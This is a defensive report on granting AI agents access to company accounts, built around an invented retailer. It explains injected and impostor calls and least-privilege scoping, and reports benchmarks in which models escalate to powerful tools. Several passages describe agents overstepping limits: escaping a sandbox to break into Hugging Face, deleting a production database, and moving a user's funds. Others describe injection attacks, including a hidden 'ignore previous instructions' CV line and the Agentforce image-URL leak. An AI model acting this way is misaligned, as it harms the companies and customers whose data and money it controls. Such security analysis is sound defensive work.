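# Giving AI agents access to company accounts: what to permit, what to record and how to detect unauthorised actions

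## How agents use company accounts and how their actions become unauthorised

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools which read or change things in other systems. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into requests, known as tool calls, to systems such as an order database, help desk, website or email platform. Those systems respond because the software presents a credential (a password, key or token) that belongs to the company. Many companies started using agents before they had settled the details. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 people by Postman, a company that makes tools for working with programming interfaces (APIs). A quarter of companies ran agents on their APIs, and four in ten had not yet worked out how those agents would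 log in.

An online outdoor clothing retailer, invented for this example along with all its figures, runs three agents. A support agent looks up orders and issues refunds, a content agent writes articles and social posts, and a marketing agent emails a list of 80,000 contacts. Together they make 20,000 tool calls a day. One person spending ten seconds on each call would need about 56 hours to read a day's worth.

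### From a customer's message to a refund

A customer writes that her jacket arrived with a broken zip and asks for her £60 back. The help desk stores the message as a ticket and starts the support agent. The runtime, the software that runs the agent, assembles one text for the model containing the retailer's instructions (refund faulty goods up to £100 within 30 days of delivery), a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, and the customer's message.

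The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to look up order 48213. Nothing happens in the order system until the runtime parses the request, attaches the retailer's credential and sends it on. The order system checks that the credential is valid and that its scope (the set of operations it allows) includes reading orders, then returns the record. The runtime appends the record to the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a refund request with an order number and an amount. The runtime attaches the credential again, and the order system marks the order as refunded and sends the payment provider an instruction to return £60. A third call posts a reply on the ticket.

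The customer never logged in to the order system, and the model never needed to see the credential.

### Who holds the authority

In that refund, the customer made the request, the model chose the call, the runtime held the credential and the order system carried out the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, starts from this separation of roles. In a conventional web shop, the customer logs in and presses a button, the program behind the button follows a fixed route, and the login session ties the refund to a person. When an agent handles the refund, the customer knows what she asked for but never sees the call, while the order system receives the call without her message.

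To keep track of who may do what, Surapani and colleagues arrange authority in five layers, which fit the retailer as follows:

- Layer 0 is the human whose request starts the work, and the source of all legitimate authority. Here that is the customer, or the manager who orders an email campaign.
- Layer 1 is the operator: the retailer, which configures the agent, writes the policy and supplies the credentials. It may forbid things that a customer asks for.
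- Layer 2 is the main agent, which interprets the task and selects tools. The review does not treat it as a trusted decision-maker.
- Layer 3 holds any sub-agents to which the main agent hands part of the work, such as a separate agent that assesses photographs of damage.
- Layer 4 is the systems acted upon: the order database, the help desk, the website and the email platform.

The runtime has no layer of its own because the layers record who holds authority and who passed it on. The runtime is equipment that the retailer operates at Layer 1.

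Authority should narrow each time it is delegated. The customer may ask for a refund on her own order, and the retailer's policy caps it at £100, so her ticket justifies a refund of at most £100 on order 48213. But the support agent's credential covers refunds on every order in the shop, because the agent also handles other customers' tickets. Much of the trouble with agents in company accounts comes from this gap between what the task justifies and what the credential allows.

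### Four kinds of unauthorised action

An unauthorised action is one that nobody entitled to approve it requested or would have approved, whether or not the software allowed it. A customer can ask for a refund on her neighbour's order, for example, but she is not entitled to approve it. Routine work can be authorised without individual approval, as when no manager signs off the £60 refund but the retailer's written policy covers it. If the retailer has no written policy on something, such as whether the agent may offer an angry customer a £10 voucher, the definition gives no clear answer and managers may disagree. An action can be unauthorised whatever the agent intended, including when it refunds £600 because it misplaced a decimal point.

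The simplest kind of unauthorised action is an out-of-scope call, in which the agent attempts something its access doesn't allow. For example, the retailer's content agent has a credential that lets it save drafts but not publish them. Someone tells it to have an article live by noon, so it sends a publish request. The website normally refuses the request, and the only result is a log entry. It is more serious when an agent gets round the restriction. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, working on a cybersecurity test in July 2026, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

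An off-task call is one that the agent's access permits but its task does not. Suppose a manager at the retailer asks the marketing agent to warn the 1,900 buyers of a rucksack about a faulty strap, and the agent emails all 80,000 contacts. The email platform permits either mailing. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the data security company Cyera, describes a real case with far worse results. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was supposed to be working in a test environment. After running into a credential problem, it sent a destructive request to the live infrastructure, and the hosting service deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy. In a smaller case from the same report, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's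 coding agent, to close one cryptocurrency position. The user said the agent also moved nearly the whole available balance, about 1,446 USDT (a token pegged to the dollar), into another of the user's wallets.

Text that the agent reads while working can also steer it, resulting in an injected call. For example, a ticket about a late parcel might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the retailer's support agent to look up another customer's latest order and paste the delivery address into the reply. Looking up orders and replying to tickets are both routine tasks for the agent.

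In an impostor call, finally, someone else uses the agent's credentials. For example, the contractor who set up the retailer's marketing agent might keep a copy of its key to the email platform and use it six months later to advertise a rival shop to the retailer's contacts. The platform's records would name the agent as the sender, although it had done nothing. Sometimes an outsider can start the agent without having the key. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, although some of those may have followed a monthly or quarterly schedule. Roughly a quarter of the dormant agents would still start on an unsigned web request from outside the company, and anyone who knew the address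 could set off some of the unsecured triggers. Nineteen percent of agents used keys or tokens that never expired.

Shared logins make impostor calls harder to notice. Pogorelec reported that three in ten respondents to the Postman survey let agents log in with ordinary shared credentials, which prevent the receiving system from distinguishing an agent from any other script. Giving each agent its own account or credential, known as an agent identity, solves that problem, but a contractor who has a copy of the key could still use it to impersonate the agent.

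### What a permission check can detect

To check permissions, the order system stores a set $G(c)$ of permitted pairs of operation and resource for each credential $c$. When a call arrives with credential $c$, operation $o$ and resource $r$, the system allows it if and only if $(o, r) \in G(c)$.

Two calls with the same credential, operation and order number therefore always get the same result. The support agent may refund order 48213 because the zip broke, or because it followed an instruction buried in a different customer's ticket. A thief with a copy of the agent's token may also send the request. The order system receives the same three inputs in each case, so it pays the refund.

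| Kind of action | Is the credential valid? | Does its scope cover the call? | Where the deciding fact lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope call | Yes | No | In the permissions that the receiving system stores |
| Off-task call | Yes | Yes | In the task that a person set |
| Injected call | Yes | Yes | In the origin of the text that led to the call |
| Impostor call | Yes | Yes | In who sent the request |

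A scope check can detect only out-of-scope calls, and only when the agent goes through the check. If the agent finds a more powerful credential in a configuration file and uses it, the receiving system has no basis for refusing the call, because the credential is valid and has sufficient scope.

According to Surapani and colleagues, fully deciding whether to allow a call would require the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope delegated for the task, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. A check inside the receiving service is often based only on who holds the credential. Scopes in OAuth, the usual standard for granting one program limited access to another, do not supply the missing information. For example, the scope "email.send" does not specify the recipients or the reason for writing to them. A valid token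 shows that the request came from a known runtime, but not whether the request fits the task.

A valid login is generally weak evidence of good faith. Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) reported that 95.8% of attack attempts came from authenticated sources. The figure covers attacks on all kinds of programming interfaces and comes from the company's own analysis, and the company sells protection for those interfaces.

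A company can make the check catch more unauthorised actions by narrowing what the agent's credential allows. If the retailer's order system lets it attach a £100 limit to the support agent's credential, the mistaken £600 refund changes from an off-task call to an out-of-scope one, and the system refuses it. Least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs for only as long as it needs it, works largely by making off-task calls out of scope in this way. Some off-task calls will still be in scope, because the support agent has to be able to refund £60 on whichever order the next ticket concerns, and the same permission lets it refund £60 on the wrong order.

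### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text that has been placed in an email or other material and follows it as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. The software may obey the line instead of treating it as part of the CV.

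The weakness comes from how the model receives its input. The runtime joins the retailer's instructions, the tool list and the customer's ticket into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is the instruction and train the model to favour it. But the marks are more tokens in the same sequence, and the training makes the model more likely to follow the instruction without guaranteeing that it will. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model can't receive instructions and data separately in this way, so the NCSC thinks prompt injection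 may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

Partial defences make an attack less likely to succeed, but Surapani and colleagues object that a failure rate of a few percent, though tolerable when only the quality of some text is at stake, is too high for actions nobody can undo, because an attacker can try again. Suppose a filter and a well-trained model together stop 98% of injected instructions, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who sends the retailer 100 tickets containing such instructions then has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

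The NCSC prefers designers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy, a term that long predates language models, is a program with broad rights that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. It acts for several parties and misuses its rights because it cannot determine whose authority should apply to a given request. The support agent fits this description closely because it holds the retailer's credential, acts for one customer and reads text from anyone who can open a ticket.

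Surapani and colleagues trace one such path. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a message that contains a request to forward some data or make a payment. It passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the user only asked it to read the invoices. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes out. The payment service has confirmed the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email, which entered at Layer 4, has used the authority of the user at Layer 0.

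On this view, the damage an injection can do depends more on the authority the agent can use at that moment than on how cleverly the attacker writes. A hidden sentence that spoils a draft when the retailer's content agent reads it could reach 80,000 inboxes (an invented figure) through the marketing agent. It also means better detection will not be enough. The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports that 47% of the developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool output. Jason Meller, a vice-president at 1Password, said that in the company's own tests models recognised phishing almost perfectly but often carried on with the task anyway. Infosecurity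 Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the risk and impact of injection, and considering not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### How often it happens

Nobody has a good estimate. The two most detailed figures come from companies that sell security products, and they measure different things.

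For Cyera's count, Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, the security press and practitioners' forums. They cleaned and grouped the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an autonomous system did harm directly in a company's production systems with no attacker involved. Because this category excludes attacks, it leaves out most injected and impostor calls.

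The report's category counts don't match its totals. It lists 59 failures of access control, 22 exposures of data or secrets and 137 cases of real-world damage, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. A chart also shows 10 cases of financial harm where the text has 19. At least one example, a leak of Sears customer records through a publicly accessible database or interface, is only loosely an agent's action. The worst cases come mostly from coding agents, and 65 of the 137 damage cases involved deleted data or code, so they are an uncertain guide to agents that answer tickets or send newsletters. Halamish and Tokarev say that the collection leans towards dramatic public incidents and almost certainly misses quiet ones. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December, when coding agents were spreading through companies. Wider use could explain the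 rise, but so could more interest in reporting. Cyera also has a commercial stake in the subject. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a blog series promoting Agent Guardian, a product Cyera launched at the Black Hat security conference that summer.

In survey results published on 13 October 2026, Salt Security reports that 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected that an AI agent did something in the past 12 months that their organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* gives the sample size as more than 380 security and technology professionals. Of those who reported a confirmed or suspected action, 53.9% mentioned an external API call or transaction, 41.9% mentioned data being changed or deleted, and 32.5% mentioned access to data the agent should not have had. These are roughly 27%, 21% and 16% of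 all respondents, and some respondents mentioned more than one type of action.

The survey question is broader than this report's definition of an unauthorised action. An agent can surprise its owners by doing something they would have approved, and a respondent who suspects an incident counts the same as one who has confirmed it. The survey can also miss incidents. Only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace an agent's full path from instruction to outcome across all their agents, so many of those who reported nothing had no reliable way of knowing whether an incident had occurred.

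Other surveys report similar figures. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations said agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security software for AI, commissioned that survey. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports the highest figure, which comes from the research firm EMA. According to TechInformed, EMA surveyed 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees for the security vendor Cequence. In these surveys, "scope" means what the organisation intended, not what a credential allows, so the answers probably mix out-of-scope calls with off-task ones.

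These surveys all count organisations rather than actions. If one in 100,000 of the retailer's tool calls were unauthorised, it would have one unauthorised call every five days; at one in 1,000, it would have twenty a day. In either case, the retailer would give the same answer to Salt's survey once its staff had noticed one.

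## Deciding which accounts and actions to permit

A valid credential lets through every call within its scope, so a company has to decide that scope before the agent starts work. The guiding rule is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975: each user or program should have only the access its work requires. Companies have mostly applied this rule to roles. Every support clerk gets the same access because nobody has time to reset a clerk's permissions for each ticket. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions as it assigns the task, and the company can avoid issuing unneeded credentials that someone could misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)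 likewise advises developers to tie permissions to the current task and to require explicit authorisation for any increase.

In practice, accounts and agents often have far more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that the holders used only 1% of their permissions. The paper also describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The job needs two read-only tools, but a common kind of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository its user can access.

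### Listing and rating the operations

The retailer chooses permissions based on what the task requires, rather than on which tools its order system offers. Refunding the faulty jacket takes four operations: read a ticket, read an order, refund an order and post a reply. The connector (the software that exposes the order system to the agent as tools) probably also offers price changes and customer exports. The agent needs neither for this task, so the retailer withholds both.

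The company then rates each remaining operation by whether it can be undone, how many people one call reaches, how sensitive the data is and how much money one call can move. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries wrote in May 2026, similarly recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to use, since nobody has a good estimate of how often agents act without authority. Rating the worst call that the operation permits is safer, because a prompt injection may let a stranger choose the arguments.

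*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) rates a tool as low-risk if it only reads, medium if it changes something that the owner can easily change back, and high if its effect is irreversible, visible to outsiders or moves money. When two ratings seem defensible, the paper uses the higher one, because an extra check does less harm than exposing a dangerous tool. The scale would rate an order lookup as low-risk however sensitive the data, so the retailer asks about data sensitivity separately.

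The retailer then chooses one of four outcomes for each operation. It allows the operation outright if even the worst call would do little harm. It allows the operation within limits if software can keep the harm small by capping an amount or fixing a recipient. It requires approval if the task sometimes needs a call that could do serious harm. It withholds the operation if the task doesn't need it, or if the retailer would not accept the worst case even with a person checking. The table shows the result for the support agent, with invented figures.

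| Operation | Can the retailer undo it? | People reached | Data exposed | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the help articles | Nothing changes | None | Public | None | Allow |
| Add an internal note to a ticket | Yes | Staff only | Whatever the agent writes | None | Allow |
| Look up an order | Not once the data is out | One customer | Name, address, purchases | None directly | Allow within limits: only orders placed by the ticket's sender, five lookups per ticket |
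| Reply on a ticket | No | One customer | Whatever the agent writes | Small | Allow within limits: only to the address that opened the ticket |
| Refund up to £100 | Rarely | One customer | None | £100 | Allow within limits: original payment method, once per order, £4,000 a day in total |
| Refund over £100 | Rarely | One customer | None | £900, the dearest order | Require approval |
| Change an order's delivery address | Until the parcel leaves | One customer | One address | The value of the parcel | Require approval |
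| Change the email address on an account | With difficulty | One customer | The whole account | Stored vouchers | Withhold: customers do this themselves after logging in |
| Export customer records | No | Every customer | Names, addresses, purchases | Hard to put a limit on | Withhold |

Even a routine address change could let a thief who knows an order number redirect a £400 coat. If the retailer gets 25 address changes and 30 large refunds a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one, approvals take just under two hours of staff time a day. With ten times as many, staff would be tempted to approve requests without checking them, so the retailer has to limit which actions need approval.

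The daily limit on total refunds matters because many small refunds can add up to a large loss. Suppose that 15,000 orders fall within the 30-day refund period and each cost at least £100. If the only limit were £100 per refund, the agent could pay out £1.5 million. It normally pays out about £2,700 a day, so a daily cap of £4,000 leaves room for normal refunds. The limit of five lookups per ticket is needed for a similar reason. Without it, an agent that can't export the records could still read them one at a time. Surapani and colleagues call such limits aggregation bounds and name their absence as one of the two main gaps in existing ways of authorising agents.

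### When no permission is the smallest

The retailer now has to find scopes that match its table, but vendors don't always offer a single best fit. One scope is smaller than another only if the other allows all the same operations and more. Two scopes, or two combinations of scopes, can both cover a task while each allows operations that the other doesn't, so neither is smaller. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their programming interfaces. Xu found that 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, had no unique smallest permission, compared with 3.2% for Google. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the permission tables, so they may not match what agents do at work.

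The retailer's marketing agent could easily face one of the examples, listing the accounts in Google Analytics. It could use a read-only scope that covers 73 operations in three services, or an editing scope that covers 148 operations in two. The editing scope covers fewer services but lets the agent make changes. For a task that only requires reading, the retailer would choose the read-only scope because its ratings give more weight to changes than to the number of services.

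Microsoft publishes a privilege level from 1 to 4 for nearly every Graph permission, but the levels often don't help in choosing between permissions. In the two modes of access with enough cases to judge, Xu found that both permissions had the same level in 67% to 74% of the competing pairs. In one case, both were at level 4, although one reached 355 endpoints (addresses that accept a particular kind of request) and the other reached 11. Somebody therefore has to read the list of operations that each permission allows.

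### Five places to narrow access

A company can limit which tools an agent sees, when it may call them, what arguments it may pass, what data it gets back and what authority its sub-agents inherit.

An agent that summarises an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete messages. Iyer and Babu point out that if those tools are on its list while it reads an attacker's email, the only defence is the model's refusal to use them. Removing them from the list helps, provided that the runtime also rejects calls to unlisted tools. Otherwise the model can still call a hidden tool by outputting its name.

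An agent should see some tools only when it needs them and is authorised to use them. In Iyer and Babu's method, the software shows a risky tool only if the task needs it next and the software has already established both the facts that the tool needs in order to work and the facts that authorise its use. For the retailer's refund tool, the first set might contain "order found" and the second "order belongs to the ticket's sender". The second fact has to come from the order system. If the agent could take it from the ticket, an attacker could forge it by writing "identity verified" there. On the researchers' own benchmark, the method eliminated injected calls to the high-risk tools that the attacks targeted, and the pattern was the same with seven commercially hosted models. The method failed when injected text could forge the authorising facts.

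Once the refund tool is on the list, the method doesn't prevent the agent from refunding the wrong amount, so the retailer also checks the arguments passed to the tool. The order number must match the ticket, and the amount may not exceed £100 or the price paid, whichever is lower.

The retailer can also limit the data returned to the support agent. To judge a refund, the agent needs the item, price and delivery date, but not the customer's phone number or other orders. An injected instruction can't make the agent reveal details it never received.

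Sub-agents should inherit as little of the main agent's access as possible. For example, a sub-agent that assesses photographs of damage needs only the photograph and a way to return "damaged", "not damaged" or "unclear". If it inherited the main agent's tools, instructions hidden in a photograph might lead it to issue a refund.

### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

Even if a company rates each operation sensibly, the combination it permits can be dangerous. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker could use that text to instruct the agent to fetch the data and send it out. This attack requires all three, so withholding any one prevents it.

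Willison describes how security researchers got Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, to leak potential customers' email addresses in September 2025. They typed instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent looked up the email addresses of other potential customers and put them into the URL of an image. Displaying the image sent the email addresses to the server in that URL. Salesforce permitted images only from approved domains, but one approved domain had expired and the researchers had bought it.

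The retailer's support agent has all three abilities, because it reads strangers' tickets, looks up orders and sends replies. This is tolerable because two limits in the table allow it to look up only the sender's orders and reply only to the sender, so an injected instruction can't make it disclose anything the sender isn't entitled to see. These limits work only if the retailer knows who the sender is. Anyone can type a neighbour's email address into a contact form, so the lookup should depend on a login or on a reply from the email address on the order. Links and images in replies also need limits, as the Salesforce case shows.

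Some people at Anthropic think that better models are solving the problem of prompt injection. In August 2026 the company published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which were running in Claude Code with a setting that screens actions automatically. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that the setting could stop an attack in which a program's testing instructions include downloading a malicious package.

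The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, they would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. However, they came from only 72 scenarios, and 72 independent tests would rule out only rates above about 4%. The scenarios also tested coding agents, which do different work from an agent that answers customers.

A stricter approach is the "rule of two", which Parkinson and colleagues include in their proposal. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of the following: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. They add that a session must keep each of these properties once it has acquired it. If an agent reads customer data and then gives up its permission to read more, the session still counts as sensitive because the data remains in the text the model works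 from. Sub-agents inherit the properties too. Nobody has yet tested how well the full proposal works. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the support agent from sending any reply or refund in a session where it had read both a ticket and an order, which covers most of its work.

### Permissions spread over several agents

Splitting the work among agents can separate the three abilities only if the agents can't pass text to one another. In the table, the support agent may add internal notes to tickets. Suppose the content agent reads those notes every Friday to find questions for the help pages, and the marketing agent takes its newsletter from the content agent's drafts. An instruction in a customer's ticket could then reach 80,000 inboxes through a note and a draft, even though the support agent has no permission to email the list.

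*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such chains before they cause harm. In its diagram, an arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads. If the two can message each other directly, arrows run both ways, because even a reply to a request can carry instructions back. Each agent's reach then includes everything it could do through the agents further along the arrows. For the retailer, the arrows run from support to content to marketing, so the support agent's reach includes sending a mass mailing.

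In a large company, almost everything would connect to everything else. Parisel therefore keeps an arrow only if the two agents' permissions lie far enough apart in the organisation, with extra weight for sensitive resources. Whoever owns the security policy sets the threshold. Permission to approve requests also counts, since an agent that can't read a file may still be able to let another agent read it. The arrows show only what could happen, and Parisel demonstrates the method on a fictional company.

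After the exercise, the retailer revises its table. It could allow only fixed categories, such as "broken zip" or "late parcel", in the notes that other agents read, or have a person read each newsletter before the marketing agent gets it.

### Whether a model will choose the smaller permission

The retailer could skip some of this work if models reliably picked the least powerful tool that would do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in eight fields. Each task comes with six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have broader powers or skip safeguards. Two models checked that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers discarded tasks in which an ordinary tool fell short or the difference in power was unclear.

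The model under test isn't told which tools are powerful, though their descriptions often make this clear. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and the second succeeds. The powerful tools work immediately. The model has five turns, and calling a powerful tool while an ordinary one remains untried counts as a violation.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B reached 33.3%. The rate was 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models more often took administrator rights or bypassed a safeguard than increased the number of people or systems affected.

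Models mostly turned to powerful tools because calls to ordinary ones had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five tasks, in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. In one task, which resembles the content agent's work, a user wants to correct the publication time of an article. A small Qwen model received a message that the publishing system was down for maintenance and that it should try again in 120 seconds. The model switched to an administrator's tool that could overwrite any field without editorial checks.

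Ordinary safety training didn't fix this. Yang and colleagues tested two small models trained to refuse harmful requests. The training steeply reduced a standard measure of harmful behaviour in both, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Prompting models to prefer minimal permissions and to retry before escalating reduced the rate, though the effect weakened as calls failed. Training aimed at the problem worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

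In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models. They tried labelling each tool's description with its class of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried the least-privilege instruction, alone and with the labels. Besides the original measure, they counted any use of a powerful tool, including after all three ordinary tools had failed once. Even then, a second call to an ordinary tool would have worked, so the powerful tool was never necessary. The table gives percentages of tasks for the five larger models, first with the default prompt and then with both the labels and the instruction.

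| Model | Powerful tool used before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 39.3 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 → 0.9 | 62.9 → 51.3 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 → 1.7 | 87.3 → 57.0 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 0.0 | 16.0 → 2.4 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 → 0.9 | 7.9 → 3.3 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

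The original measure makes some models look much more careful than they are. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on it with the default prompt, but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of tasks. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. For example, when Qwen3.5-397B was asked to publish an article without labels, it tried one ordinary tool and then used a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

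Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. A retailer might well prefer that. Labels that gave an irrelevant fact, the tool's response time, didn't help any model. Labels in which 30% of the costs were random still helped the two small models the researchers tried them on, but this also means a model can follow a wrong label. A company that uses labels should write them itself rather than rely on the tool's supplier.

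These tests did not include newer models. In both runs of ToolPrivBench, the newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.2 and the newest Anthropic model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Parkinson and colleagues used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the labels but did not test it on the tasks. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) report that ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege on a separate benchmark, FORTIS. Errors increased when requests were incomplete or the wording stressed convenience.

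Tu and Tu also trained a small model to use less authority. The share of runs in which it used more than the task needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The 0.79% figure comes from the best of three training runs, on tasks they wrote themselves. They still want permission checks and isolation around the model.

Xu's results are more encouraging. Six frontier models chose from lists that included both minimal and broader permissions, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. However, in 22.1% of decisions, another option on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Models may do better when choosing a permission is their only task than when they are trying to finish a job and a tool has just failed. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks.

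The retailer's easiest remedy is to have the runtime retry temporary errors itself, so that the model seldom sees them. The most reliable remedy is to withhold the powerful tool whenever an ordinary one is sufficient. Instructions and labels are worth adding, but the retailer should write the permission table on the assumption that the agent will eventually use every tool it has.

### Customer data and the advice to stay with low-risk tasks

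The Australian Signals Directorate and the other five agencies recommend narrow permissions, and also write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the retailer's support agent, since nearly every ticket involves a customer's name, address and purchase.

The agencies have good reason to be cautious, because security practices and methods of testing agents are still immature. Until these improve, the agencies want companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. In one of their scenarios, which is close to the retailer's case, a company lets an agent sort support tickets and fetch account details. It adds another firm's scheduling component without examining its privileges, and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component,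 reaches sensitive account functions through the agent, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. A parcel-tracking page would remove many of the retailer's tickets at much lower risk.

In a July 2026 post on its security blog, Microsoft assumes that agents will work across email, files and tickets, and focuses on how to restrict them. It recommends roles built around small tasks, such as "create a draft ticket", with limits on which resources and data an agent can use and which kinds of operation it can perform. Extra rights should expire when the job is done. Companies should also review each agent's combined permissions, because access to email, files and tickets may look low-risk separately but together allow actions that nobody approved as a whole.

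The case for this approach is that much of the work worth giving to an agent involves somebody's data, and the possible harm depends on how much data the agent can reach and what it can do with it. Microsoft has an interest in this view because it sells both agents and the software that controls their access, but it is frank about how confinement fails. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants more write access than it meant to, and nobody removes the excess.

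The two positions are closer than the agencies' sentence suggests. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones, safeguards that would have little purpose if agents did only trivial work. The retailer can make a reasonable case for its support agent because, under the limits in the table, one bad ticket should at most disclose one customer's orders or cost £100. A clinic whose tickets describe patients' symptoms would have a much weaker case under the same limits, since a single disclosure could do serious, irreversible harm.

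The agencies' advice to widen access in stages suits the retailer whichever view it takes. The support agent could begin by drafting replies for staff to send, then answer delivery questions alone, then issue refunds up to £20 and finally up to £100. Staff would review its work before each new stage and return it to the previous one if something went wrong. They would need to review a lot of work, because even if they checked 500 refunds and found none unauthorised, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one every three days at 60 refunds a day.

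## Choosing messaging channels, websites and servers

The support agent is allowed to reply to customers, but the same reply carries different risks in an email, a live chat and a public post. Channels differ in who can write text that the agent reads, how many people one message reaches, and whether anyone can stop a message before it arrives.

For most channels, a good starting point is to let the agent write drafts that a person sends. Platforms differ in whether a credential can restrict the agent to drafting.

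| Platform | Permission or role | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.compose` | Write drafts and also send them |
| Outlook, through Microsoft Graph | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Read, write and delete messages, including drafts, but not send them |
| Slack | `chat:write` | Post in any channel the app has joined |
| Facebook Pages | `pages_manage_posts` | Create, edit and delete posts, with no version limited to drafts |
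| WordPress | Contributor | Write drafts but not publish them |

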